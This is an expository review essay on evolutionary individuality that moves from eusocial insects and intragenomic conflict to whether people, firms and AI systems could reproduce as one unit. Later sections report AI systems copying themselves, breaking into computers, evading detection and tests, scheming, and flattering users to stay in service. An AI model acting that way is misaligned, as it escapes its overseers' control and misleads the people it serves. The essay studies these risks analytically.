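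The 2009 model also left out permanent classes such as queens and workers. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, modelled colonies in which one queen does all the reproducing. All six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. But if the workers' genes have an influence, the workers must be related to the queen, because otherwise she can't pass on the genes behind an improvement. Any relatedness above zero is enough. This helps explain how queens could later evolve to mate with many males while the colony remained an agent.

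Twyman and Gardner also let a new variant arrive as a complete group, for example by migration. They suggest this might restore link 4 for the policed groups in the 2009 model. But all six links fail if workers lay eggs or a colony has several breeding queens. Biologists have found one queen completely controlling reproduction only in some stingless bees and some ants, so even a honeybee colony meets the conditions only approximately.

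### Conflicts that survive inside organisms

Most animals and plants also meet these conditions only approximately. The *t-haplotype* in house mice is a variant of a large section of one chromosome. A male with one copy typically passes it to 90% or more of his offspring instead of half, because it impairs sperm that carry the ordinary version. Many forms of the t-haplotype kill embryos that inherit two copies.

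Suppose both parents carry one copy of such a form. Half of the mother's eggs and 90% of the father's successful sperm have it, so 45% of their embryos inherit two copies and die. With fair meiosis, 25% would die. The t-haplotype can therefore spread even though carriers lose nearly half of some litters. Biologists can still explain most of what the mouse does, such as feeding and avoiding predators, by its contribution to the mouse's own reproduction.

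Male sterility in flowering plants, which can benefit mitochondrial genes at the expense of nuclear ones, is a similar case. Okasha argues that we can treat male sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes that cause it, but not as a goal of the plant.

The philosopher Robert Wilson, reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, thinks this switch from plant to genes is less necessary than Okasha claims. We still regard people as agents when their desires conflict, so a plant with one internal conflict could also remain an agent. We might say the plant tolerates its mitochondrial genes. Wilson makes a similar point about fire ants, in which workers with one genetic make-up decapitate queens with another. A biologist could describe this as a gene eliminating its rival, or as something the workers do.

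Wilson seems right that unity of purpose is a matter of degree. But saying that the plant tolerates male sterility explains very little. If we consider the genes separately, we expect mitochondrial genes to cause the sterility and nuclear genes to counteract it, which is what biologists have found. Considering the genes separately is therefore worthwhile when it predicts something that the single-agent description doesn't.

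### The paradox of the organism

Organisms hold together even though their parts can gain by undermining them, a puzzle Richard Dawkins named the *paradox of the organism*. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* describes genetic conflicts as ever-present in sexually reproducing eukaryotes. These conflicts extend well beyond meiotic drive. Some pieces of DNA copy themselves around the genome, and others convert the matching chromosome so that every offspring inherits them.

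These selfish elements should make the single-agent assumption unreliable. But *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* notes that biologists who assume animals maximise their fitness have been very successful at explaining behaviour such as foraging, parental care and cooperation.

The title refers to Leigh's answer, that most genes in an organism benefit from suppressing the few that harm it. Suppose a common selfish element reduces its carriers' offspring by 20%, and a gene elsewhere in the genome can suppress it but reduces offspring by 1%. The suppressor should spread quickly. If the element reduces offspring by only 0.5%, suppressing it loses more offspring than it saves, but the element also does little harm. The rest of the genome therefore benefits most from suppressing the most disruptive elements.

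In *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict* (2023), Manus Patten, Martijn Schenkel and Arvid Ågren re-examined the paradox and distinguished selfish elements that distort their own transmission from those that distort the organism's other traits. This distinction helps explain why a mouse with the t-haplotype can still behave much like any other mouse, because the t-haplotype mainly affects which sperm succeed. The three argued that an organism can remain the main fitness-maximising agent because selfish elements depend partly on its success and it has mechanisms to control them. They also called for quantitative measures of internal conflict and organismality. Ågren and Patten edited a 2025 volume on the subject, *The Paradox of the Organism*.

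Grafen holds that an individual's interests are those of the largest set of genes with a common interest. In *Genetic dissent and individual compromise* (2014), David Haig argues that this idea of a genetic majority works less well for behaviour towards relatives. He points to *genomic imprinting*, in which a gene's effect depends on which parent it came from.

Imagine an animal who can give up one offspring so that her half-sister raises three more. They have the same mother but unrelated fathers. Hamilton's rule gives different answers for different genes:

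| Gene in the helper | Chance that the half-sister has a copy | Benefit (rb) | Does helping pay, at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the mother | 1/2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Inherited from the father | 0 | 0 | No |
| Same effect whichever parent it came from | 1/4 | 0.75 | No |

No option is best for all of the animal's genes, so we can't say what she is "trying" to do until we know which genes influence the decision. Haig proposes viewing an organism as an arbiter among competing interests. On this view, an organism can be a coherent agent that settles on one course of action even though not all of its genes benefit.

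A colony can also stay unified partly because its members lack the information to act on a conflict of interest. When a honeybee queen has mated with several males, each worker would gain most by raising her full sisters as new queens. Bourke explains that the workers don't do this because they can't effectively tell full sisters from half-sisters.

### Agency through information and credit

Parts that don't conflict still need coordination to act together. In 2022, Richard Watson, Michael Levin and Christopher Buckley made coordination central to individuality in *Design for an Individual*. They compared the origin of a new individual to learning in a neural network, where simple units become able to solve a problem together as their connections change.

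A network has to solve *credit assignment*, or work out which connections contributed to a good or bad result. Groups of cells have a similar problem. Suppose two identical cells do well only if one feeds while the other stands guard. A fixed instruction would make both feed or both guard. If each chooses at random, they succeed half the time, and neither action is better on average. To succeed every time, each cell needs to respond to what the other is doing. Success depends on how the cells' actions combine, so we can't credit either action separately.

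Watson, Levin and Buckley hypothesised that new individuals evolve under the same conditions that allow networks to learn to solve problems of this kind. They suggested that selection on the parts could organise these relationships without high relatedness or selection among groups. In Gardner and Grafen's approach, by contrast, a group counts as an agent only if selection within it has stopped.

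*Mind Everywhere* also defines agents broadly, as systems that can promote their goals. A collection of parts is an agent to the extent that they are integrated well enough to achieve goals at a different scale from their own. The paper treats intelligence as the ability to reach a goal by different means, and this ability comes in degrees. By this definition, researchers can test whether a group of cells is an agent by disturbing it and seeing whether it still reaches the same result, without knowing how it evolved.

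A system's goal can differ from the benefit that led selection to favour its behaviour. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. A steady light level is therefore their goal in the behavioural sense, but the evolutionary benefit is probably something associated with the right light level, such as avoiding predators.

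Flexible behaviour can also be misleading. *Portia* spiders take detours to reach prey they can no longer see, as if they had planned a route, but Okasha reports that experiments found a much simpler rule, based on whether the spider sees horizontal lines. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, accept that goal-based explanations can be shorter and can suggest useful hypotheses, but warn that they risk leaving things out.

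The learning account explains how parts might coordinate, but it's less clear why they would keep working for the same end. Good communication can also help some parts exploit the rest, as it does among the cells of an advanced tumour. *Goal Assembly as a Formalism of Evolvable Design* (Czégel, 2025) includes this difficulty in a mathematical scheme that combines the goals of small parts into the goals of larger ones. Changes that improve the whole can pass down to its parts, much as training adjusts a neural network. But if the parts can evolve on their own, selection may favour changes in them that don't suit the whole. Czégel suggests that this conflict could lead to control from above and a new evolutionary individual.

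### Individuals that aren't agents, and agents that aren't individuals

A Darwinian individual doesn't have to be a unified agent. The *Pseudomonas* mats on reeds can vary, reproduce and pass on their traits while their cells compete to outgrow each other. The t-haplotype causes a milder conflict of this kind in mice, which are far more integrated. Selection on a whole makes it more like a unified agent only when selection among its parts is too weak to interfere. Even then, the parts may do almost nothing together, as in the aphid clone, which has no internal conflict.

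A unified agent doesn't have to be a Darwinian individual either. A mule finds food and avoids danger as coherently as a horse does, but it almost never has offspring. Its abilities come from selection on the ancestors of its horse and donkey parents. Similarly, a completely sterile worker ant behaves in ways that serve her colony's reproduction. Selection may therefore be needed to explain where an agent's abilities came from, but the agent itself doesn't have to reproduce.

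This also applies to partnerships such as the bobtail squid and its bacteria. A person and an AI system could likewise act as one agent without leaving offspring pairs. Cooperation in such partnerships may benefit only one side. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* points out that a microbe can contribute to its host's physiology without gaining any fitness. How well the parts of a whole work together is therefore weak evidence of which parts benefit.

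## How could people and AI systems come to reproduce as a unit?

If a person who works closely with an AI system has a child, the child inherits genes from the person but gets a different AI system or none. Natural selection can act on such pairs only if they produce new pairs that resemble them. In 2023, Rainey argued that one simple rule could make pairs reproduce in this way.

### A device that passes from parent to child

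In Rainey's proposal, every person has a device with an AI system that learns from its user. When someone has a child, the family copies the contents of the parent's device onto a new one for the child. The child then grows up with an AI system that starts with what the parent's system had learned.

The pairs would meet Lewontin's three conditions. They would vary because each AI system would have learned from a different person. Some of these differences may affect how many children people have, since phones already influence people's health, travel and choice of partner. The child's pair would also resemble the parent's without any addition to human DNA, because the child would inherit the contents of the parent's device along with the parent's genes.

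For example, suppose one family's AI has learned to recognise the early signs of an illness that runs in the family. If this helps more of the family survive to have children, their version of the AI becomes more common along with their genes. A gene that makes people more willing to follow the AI's advice could spread for the same reason. The devices already depend on people, and over many generations people might come to depend on the devices just as much.

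The copying rule is an ecological scaffold, like the reeds that kept the bacterial mats apart. Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have a device and pass on its contents. Parents already hand down old phones without such a law, and a child with a new phone often gets the parents' apps and subscriptions. He expects selection on the pairs of people and devices to make the partners increasingly dependent on each other, until they no longer need the law.

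That last step seems the weakest. A dependent child would need an AI system, but not necessarily a copy of the parents' system. The child could switch to a better one, and the new pair would no longer resemble the old one. The simulated microbes that evolved reliable inheritance couldn't switch partners, because each new group started from a single parent group and couldn't take in members from elsewhere.

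Rainey also asks whether the contents should come from one parent or both. He thinks one parent would probably work best, because mitochondria from both parents would compete inside the child. Two inherited AI systems could compete in a similar way. If software merged them, a version that tended to displace the other would spread even if it gave the child worse advice.

Governments or religious groups could also interfere with the copying, and Rainey's worst case is an algorithm that steers people towards such a group's goals. Interference would also weaken inheritance. If a ministry put the same contents on every child's device, a child's AI would be no more like the parents' AI than like anyone else's.

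Even so, the rule requires much less than making human groups reproduce would. Rainey says that to make groups reproduce, a government would have to assign people to groups, stop them from moving or having children outside their group, and split the groups that met some target. He thinks such a system would need constant enforcement because individuals would gain by breaking its rules.

### Would a hammer qualify too?

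Rainey considers the objection that AI devices are just another kind of tool. Hammers can also affect people's survival and reproduction, and makers change their design in response to users. He accepts that people and hammers can come to depend on each other and that such combinations deserve study. But a hammer barely responds to its user, whereas an AI system can learn from a person and immediately influence what the person does, so people and AI could adapt to each other much faster.

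This answer explains why AI might have a larger effect, but the ability to learn isn't one of Lewontin's conditions. A family farm seems to meet those conditions about as well as a device does, yet few people would call a family and its farm a new kind of individual. Farms differ, a good farm can support more children, and a child who inherits the farm gets the same soil and buildings.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey says that tools and dams usually remain part of the environment, even when they outlast their makers, whereas an inherited AI system would become part of how a child develops. Language is a difficult case for this distinction because children need it to develop normally, yet Rainey doesn't think that people and their language form a new individual.

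AI may differ from language in that children learn a language from many people, while a copied device has a single source. If so, whether people and AI could reproduce as a unit depends less on the AI's intelligence than on how faithfully families can copy it.

### How much would survive a generation?

Companies often update the AI systems they run, and an update may overwrite some of what a system has learned from a particular user. This *user-specific state* makes one family's AI different from another's.

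Suppose a child receives a complete copy of a parent's user-specific state at birth and has a child of her own 25 years later. If updates overwrite a proportion u of what remains each year, the proportion she can pass on is

(1 − u)²⁵

If u is 10%, this is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. The table uses the same calculation for other rates and for shorter generations.

| Overwritten each year | Left after 6 months | Left after 2 years | Left after 25 years |
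|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 98% | 78% |
| 10% | 95% | 81% | 7% |
| 50% | 71% | 25% | 0.000003% |

To keep even half of the inherited state for 25 years, updates could overwrite no more than about 2.7% of it a year.

This loss would greatly weaken selection, because almost none of one generation's gains would carry over to the next. Suppose the AI systems of the most successful parents score 10 points above average on some useful quality, and updates replace whatever they overwrite with the average version. The children's systems would be only 0.7 points above average by the time the children become parents, and the grandchildren's systems would be 0.05 points above average at the same age.

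These percentages are invented, and real inheritance could be more faithful. The child's AI learns from her while she grows up in the same family, so it may relearn some of what it lost. A company could also copy a file of memories unchanged from one model to the next. But the new model might use the file differently, so the AI's behavior could still change.

### One AI system across society

In 2025, Rainey and Hochberg argued in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into a single unit of selection. Unlike Rainey's previous proposal, this one did not rely on families copying their devices. They imagine an AI system that spreads throughout society and works as a unit but doesn't reproduce. The system advises people, mediates between them and learns from how they respond. Economic competition could favour such a system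 without anyone planning it.

Rainey and Hochberg compare a combined unit of people and AI to the complex cell. The AI would be an information centre that coordinates people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while people would supply reproduction, energy and bodies. But they acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the two microbes that formed the complex cell had reproduced independently before they joined. People make AI, so in this respect it is more like agriculture or language.

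*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary from Rainey's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists some early signs. AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI systems, which then change how people behave. People also rely on AI for memory and decisions, which may make AI harder to do without. People in a modern city also influence and depend on each other, and neither influence nor dependence amounts to reproduction.

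A single global system would also have no rivals to outreproduce. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025), a blog post about the paper, describes the idea as competition between hybrids of cultures and AI. Those hybrids would be rivals, but they would still need to produce offspring, which societies rarely do.

Rainey and Hochberg think it is difficult to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

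*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026), a published response to Rainey and Hochberg, argues that people and AI could become one evolutionary individual without becoming one cognitive individual. To become a cognitive individual, they would need to maintain and revise shared memories of events over time, and use them for many purposes. A navigation system may become indispensable to a driver and still be only an external aid. Shi thinks nobody has yet shown the strongest kind of integration between people and AI. He presents his argument as an addition to Rainey and Hochberg's, not a refutation.

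### Three routes to a joint individual

Biologists usually explain transitions in individuality as the joining of existing lineages. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey asks whether a lineage could instead produce a new component and then begin to inherit it. He calls this an *autogenic transition*. Transmissible cancers also began within a lineage, but they never became part of their hosts. Rainey considers AI a more promising case because people make it and could pass it on to their children.

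He describes three routes by which humans and AI might form a new individual.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | How would human–AI pairs inherit their traits? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | No, its makers retrain and update it | They would not, because the pairs have no offspring pairs |
| Replicating AI | Yes, as a separate evolving lineage | Through a lasting partnership between human and AI lineages |
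| Inherited AI | Only when people copy it for their children | From parent to child, along with the person's genes |

*Persistent AI* includes the system that Rainey and Hochberg imagined, and Rainey thinks current large language models broadly fit this description. Retraining lets such a system keep its improvements, so it can change a great deal without reproducing. It can also change which people have the most children. For example, if an AI system introduced most couples, people whom it matched well might have larger families. But selection would then act on people in an environment that contains AI. Rainey concludes that this route falls short because the combination of people and AI does not reproduce.

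Rainey allows for a borderline case, in which institutions let people reproduce only in partnership with particular AI systems. For instance, two communities might require different systems, and one might grow faster. People's reproductive success would then depend on their partnership with an AI system, though the system itself would never reproduce. He thinks this would move towards a transition without completing it.

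*Replicating AI* resembles the origin of the complex cell more closely, since people and AI systems would already have lineages of their own. Each could evolve to benefit from the other, but their interests could also come to conflict. Rainey expects they would then need safeguards like those in living partnerships, such as policing, sanctions or a choice of partners. It would also be hard to say what counts as reproduction if engineers designed part of each new generation.

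*Inherited AI* generalizes the 2023 proposal. Rainey considers it the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition and says the copying rule matters more than the device. He also says that this route and the replicating one could lead to the same result. An independent AI lineage might become permanently attached to human families, or something that families made might become part of what they inherit.

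The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that the paper aims to identify the conditions by which biologists could recognise a transition, not to predict one. The institute also announced a workshop on the subject in Plön in November 2026.

### Firms that copy themselves

Businesses, like families, could come to reproduce as a unit with AI systems. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* points out that businesses are already separate organisations that vary and compete, although they don't ordinarily reproduce. AI could change this if a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions became part of software that others could copy. The copy could start up elsewhere and recruit new people, producing a new firm that resembles the old one. Market competition would then favour the combinations of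 business and AI that most reliably produced others like themselves.

In a short 2026 abstract, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt argues that organisations rarely reproduce now because training people and transferring a structure take so many resources. AI agents that work alongside people could learn how the organisation operates and then copy their own source code to start a new one, which would hire and train people for the remaining jobs. An organisation that failed to obtain enough resources could not reproduce.

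Schönfeldt also expects people and AI agents in these organisations to benefit from dividing their work, which would make them more dependent on each other. He concludes that this could trigger a transition even if nobody intended it. His results are preliminary because he compared the organisations with known biological transitions and used no data from real firms. His agreement with Rainey isn't independent support, since Rainey thanks him in his own paper for ideas about business structures.

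Restaurant chains already copy recipes, procedures and training manuals into new branches and hire local staff, which suggests that firms can copy much of their organisation without AI. But a head office usually decides where to open a branch and can change all the branches at once. For selection to shape firms as it shapes bodies, new firms would need to keep their differences and pass them on.

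It is also less clear that people would reproduce as part of the firm. Suppose a firm with 50 employees founds a copy of itself and hires 50 strangers. The new firm inherits its AI agents and routines from the old one, but not its people, much as a young squid inherits its parents' genes but gets its light-producing bacteria from the sea. The employees' children may work anywhere.

Firms that copy themselves could become Darwinian individuals without completing a transition that included people, because their employees would still have children outside the firm. The employees would resemble parts that a firm replaces in each generation, and selection among firms could change how firms choose and train them.

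### Families, firms and models change at different speeds

Firms also have much shorter generations than people. Suppose two versions of something begin equally common, and one leaves 10% more offspring than the other in every generation. If both pass on their traits perfectly, the version with more offspring will make up 72% of the population after ten generations. Ten generations take 250 years for families with 25-year generations, 20 years for firms that copy themselves every two years, and ten days for a program that copies itself every day.

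Short generations also leave less time for updates to erase what each copy inherited. If updates erase 10% of what remains each year, a firm that reproduces after two years can pass on 81% of its inherited state, compared with 7% for a family. Fast-reproducing firms therefore seem more likely than families to evolve through their AI systems. The people in them would still reproduce at the human rate, so any rapid changes would be in hiring, training and behaviour, not in human genes.

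AI models could change much faster than human generations, which could threaten families. If a company replaces its model every six months, it will release 50 models in the 25 years between a woman's birth and her child's. The company will probably choose each model for things such as sales or test results, which may be unrelated to how many children its users raise. The AI might therefore change 50 times before selection on the human–AI pair could respond once. Frank drew a similar conclusion from cancer, where parts that evolve much faster than the whole can do it more harm.

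### AI that evolves for itself

Szathmáry worries about AI that evolves without a human partner. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) use the title term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection. They distinguish two ways this could happen.

In a *breeder* scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. A company might make 100 versions of a model, keep the ten that do best on a test, and build the next versions from those. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. Programs might copy themselves onto any computer they could reach, and those that made the most copies would become the most common, whether or not anybody wanted them. Müller and colleagues say that selfish replication of this kind reliably produces cheating, parasitism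 and deception, even in very simple systems.

The breeder scenario could turn into the ecosystem one, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Breeders have mostly selected farm animals for traits that don't help them escape, such as more wool in sheep. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could also make a system better at deceiving people and escaping their control.

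The news release also warns that any imperfect control will favour whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose one unauthorised program in 10,000 is hard to detect. Each search deletes 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply at the same rate. Evasive programs make up 0.5% of the total after one search, 20% after two and about 93% after three.

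Evolving AI could also change faster than living things. According to the release, it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that AI could find and adopt useful code from elsewhere, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other lineages.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), agrees that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, but he thinks Müller and colleagues overestimate how close AI is to evolving in the wild. He compares current AI to domesticated animals, which people have bred for traits they want, such as obedience.

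In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that an AI system that seems to deceive people has no interest of its own in doing so. A moth that looks like something else may survive to leave more offspring, so selection can improve its disguise. A chatbot's future copies, however, don't depend on whether it fools its user. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents into the wild.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge complex systems only by how they behave, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders also selected animals by how they looked and behaved, for thousands of years before anyone understood genetics. The comparison is less reassuring if the systems can recognise and evade the tests, which dogs could not do.

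The latest evidence on self-copying gives some support to the warning. Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without anyone telling them to, and have broken into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution. A system that can copy itself doesn't evolve unless its copies differ and pass on their differences. Boudry therefore seems right that this isn't yet Darwinian evolution in the wild, though the ability to self-copy removes one obstacle to it.

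However, his claim that a chatbot's behaviour has no effect on its future copies may be too strong. If a company measures how long people use each version and builds the next one from the most popular, a version that flatters its users could have more descendants. This is still breeding, because the company chooses which version to build on, but it may favour a trait the company didn't intend to select.

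Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, include such pressures in a proposed test of whether an AI system can become a lineage. They would check for five properties:

- **Replication:** the system can create new instances by itself.
- **Heredity:** its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- **Variation:** it can rewrite, retrain or combine parts of itself.
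- **Selection:** rewards, user engagement, sales or the ability to avoid detection affect which versions survive.
- **Access:** it can use outside resources such as browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of which versions came from which. Their test is for AI systems alone, but such records would also help biologists study Rainey's pairs or Schönfeldt's firms by showing what each new AI system had inherited and from where.

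A system could pass this test without forming a partnership with people. If it spread freely from computer to computer, its transmission would be horizontal, the kind that made the algae in the jellyfish experiment more harmful to their hosts. If people copied an AI system only from parent to child, its transmission would be vertical, and selection would favour systems that helped the family have more children. This would hold only while the system had no other way to spread, and software is much easier to copy to strangers than a mitochondrion is.

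## Which criteria could a human-AI hybrid meet?

A partnership between people and AI could meet some of the tests for being a single individual and fail others. Three cases show which tests are easier to meet:

- **The assistant:** A woman uses an AI assistant every day for work and personal advice. A company runs the same model for millions of other people.
- **The implant:** A paralysed man has electrodes in his brain. A program called a *decoder* translates their signals into movements of a cursor and adjusts itself as the signals change.
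- **The firm:** A business consists of 20 people and several hundred AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Two of the criteria are that the parts have the same fitness interests and that something stops them from competing. To apply these, we need to know what would count as success for an AI system, the way leaving surviving offspring counts as success for a person.

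### What could an AI system's fitness interest be?

A part's fitness interest is whatever would increase its own expected reproduction or copying. For an AI model, the closest equivalents are having more copies in use, staying in service longer and attracting money for further development. These can conflict. Revenue from a highly profitable model may fund the successor that replaces it, while a less profitable model may stay in service for years because a few customers have built their software around it.

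The answer also depends on which part of an AI system we consider.

| Part | How it could last or spread | What would help it |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | It lasts only while the user continues it | The user's attention |
| A trained model | A company runs copies of it on many computers | Demand and low running costs |
| What the system has stored about one user | The company transfers it to the next model | The user staying with the company |
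| A trait, such as a friendly tone | Developers reproduce it in later models | Popularity with users or developers |

Boudry cites the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" rather than on whole systems that must survive. Drexler also points out that one AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop. Such a system may have no lasting part whose interests we could compare with a person's.

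A trait can also outlast the model it came from. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*, the company had used what it learned from GPT-4o to shape the tone and conversational style of later models.

### Fitness, training and profit

A model's fitness interest can differ from its *trained objective*, the score that developers adjust the model to increase. Suppose a company trains two versions of an assistant to give advice that experts rate highly. The first scores 90 out of 100, and 70% of its users renew their subscriptions. The second scores 85, but 80% renew because it agrees with them more often. If the company keeps the second version, agreeing with users has helped that version stay in service despite its lower score on the trained objective.

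The company's interest may also be different. If bad advice from the second version leads to lawsuits that cost more than the extra subscriptions bring in, the company would have been better off keeping the first. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it because the update flattered users too much. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, but it did not want all of the resulting behaviour.

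None of this shows what a model is aiming for. *The behavioral selection model*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that we should expect AI systems to have motivations that produce behaviour which gets those motivations selected. Very different motivations can do this. Suppose three systems all praise a user's mediocre poem. One is trying to get a high rating, another is trying to gain influence to use later for some other purpose, and the third has only learned a habit of flattery.

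Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls these three types *fitness-seekers*, *schemers* and *kludges*. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes kludges as pursuing a set of substitutes for success in training, such as saying flattering things. If all three systems behave the same way in training, developers can't use their ratings to determine which type they have. So we can't conclude that a model is trying to stay in service just because its flattery helps it do so.

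### Does the idea apply to something people design?

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could make the most influential AI systems selfish. He expected systems altruistic towards people to be less fit than selfish ones, and he thought competition could weaken safety measures.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so competition to reproduce can favour docility. Which traits it favours depends on who chooses the parents and what they choose them for.

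Boudry and Friederich treat control of reproduction as the mark of domestication. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated, but this doesn't make them safe. An army could select AI systems for their ability to kill, just as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting.

Boudry and Friederich also question whether it helps to describe domesticated things as having interests. People's liking for floppy ears and soft fur already explains why cocker spaniels have them. Saying that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing these traits isn't strictly wrong, in their view, but it adds nothing. They think talk of selfish replicators is useful mainly when no intelligent agent is doing the selecting.

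This seems right for traits that developers choose deliberately. But Darwin also described *unconscious selection*, in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without intending to change it. A company that keeps whichever model users return to most often could favour flattery in the same way. We might then predict the flattery from what keeps a model in service, but not from the company's stated aims. The idea of a fitness interest can therefore apply to a designed part, but it is most informative about traits that nobody meant to select.

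*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive, the opposite of selfish. But it warns that a sycophantic AI may confirm people's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions and make their thinking more extreme. A submissive system is therefore not necessarily good for its user. Harmful influence also doesn't require intelligence or a wish to dominate. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple but has evolved to manipulate mammals.

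### Why relatedness can't align people and AI

A person and an AI system share no genes, so relatedness can't align their interests, just as it can't align those of partners from different species. The assistant may have learned the woman's opinions and writing style, and copying it could spread those, but not her genes.

Copies of the same model are like genetically identical organisms. Anything that increases the model's use benefits them all equally, in the limited sense in which an AI can benefit. If a firm's AI agents are all copies of one model, their fitness interests are therefore closer to each other's than to those of the firm's employees.

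A model that serves millions of people resembles a horizontally transmitted partner because it can replace the users it loses. Suppose a model has 1 million users, and a change makes it more entertaining but worse for them. If 50,000 people leave because of the harm and 100,000 new ones join, the model ends up with 1.05 million users. *Buchnera* bacteria can't make up for harming their aphid hosts by spreading to unrelated aphids, because they pass only from mother to offspring.

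The comparison with microbes is limited because a microbe may exploit one host and then move to another, whereas a company usually gives the same model to many people at once. A change that quickly harmed most users would probably drive them away. The greatest risk therefore comes from harm that is slow, hard to notice or limited to a small group of users.

Boudry and Friederich describe a different kind of horizontal transmission, in which developers copy useful features from one line of AI systems to another. They argue that this mixes the lines of descent, so natural selection has less effect. Such copying would also make human-AI pairs less distinct. If a family's assistant developed a useful ability and every company copied it, the ability would soon give the family's descendants no advantage over anyone else's.

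### How the three cases compare

No case meets every criterion. The table is based on the assumptions that children do not inherit their parents' AI systems and that new firms recruit their own staff.

| Criterion | Person and commercial assistant | Person and adaptive implant | Firm of people and AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reproduction | No | No | Possible for the agents and routines, but not the people |
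| Aligned fitness interests | Weak: the model can gain from other users | Little conflict, but the decoder barely has a fitness interest | Partial: all may benefit from the firm, but most can succeed elsewhere |
| Suppressed internal competition | Weak: the user can switch, but may not notice harm | Mostly met, because the decoder has little to compete for | Partial: depends on how the firm chooses which agents to keep |
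| Division of labour | Yes, in function | Yes, in function | Yes, in function |
| Mutual dependence | Mostly one-sided | Strong for the person, weak for the maker | Strong for the firm, weaker for each replaceable part |

None of the cases has a reproductive division of labour, but this doesn't count against them, since partners of different species don't have one either.

### A person with a commercial assistant

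The woman and her assistant divide their work easily. She decides what to write and judges the result, while the assistant finds information and produces drafts. But her use of the assistant affects her fitness and the model's differently. She may benefit from solving a problem quickly and spending the evening with her family, while a model that the company judges by hours of use would do better if she kept talking to it.

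GPT-4o's history shows that users' responses to a model can affect how long a company keeps it. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company restored it for paying subscribers after strong objections. GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style, and some users had become attached to the model.

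OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's style. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use it in their own software at that time.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest. In 402 of them (27%), users expressed emotional attachment, such as treating the model as a companion. Only 93 (6.3%) expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Some users complained that losing the model without notice had damaged their business. Others objected to losing the choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

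These posts came from people who were already protesting, so they can't show how common such attachment was among all users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. But the paper also says there was no known published study that had measured the claims behind the protest.

The objections apparently delayed the model's removal from ChatGPT by about six months but didn't prevent it. By early 2026, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day, though 0.1% of 100 million people would be 100,000. We can't separate the effect of attachment from the effect of disrupted work, since OpenAI responded to both.

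This case weakens Boudry's claim that a deployed chatbot has no stake in how it affects people, because the model's time in service depended partly on how users felt about it. However, a single delay in retiring a model does not amount to evolution by natural selection. For user attachment to shape later models through selection, companies would have to keep choosing the traits that produced it, intentionally or not. GPT-4o's tone influenced later models, which could be one step of this kind, but OpenAI may have chosen the parts it thought were good for users.

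The woman can try to suppress the conflict by switching assistants when hers serves her badly, much as legumes sanction their root bacteria. But legumes respond to how much nitrogen they receive. If the woman judges her assistant by how pleasant its answers are, she may reward one that harms her.

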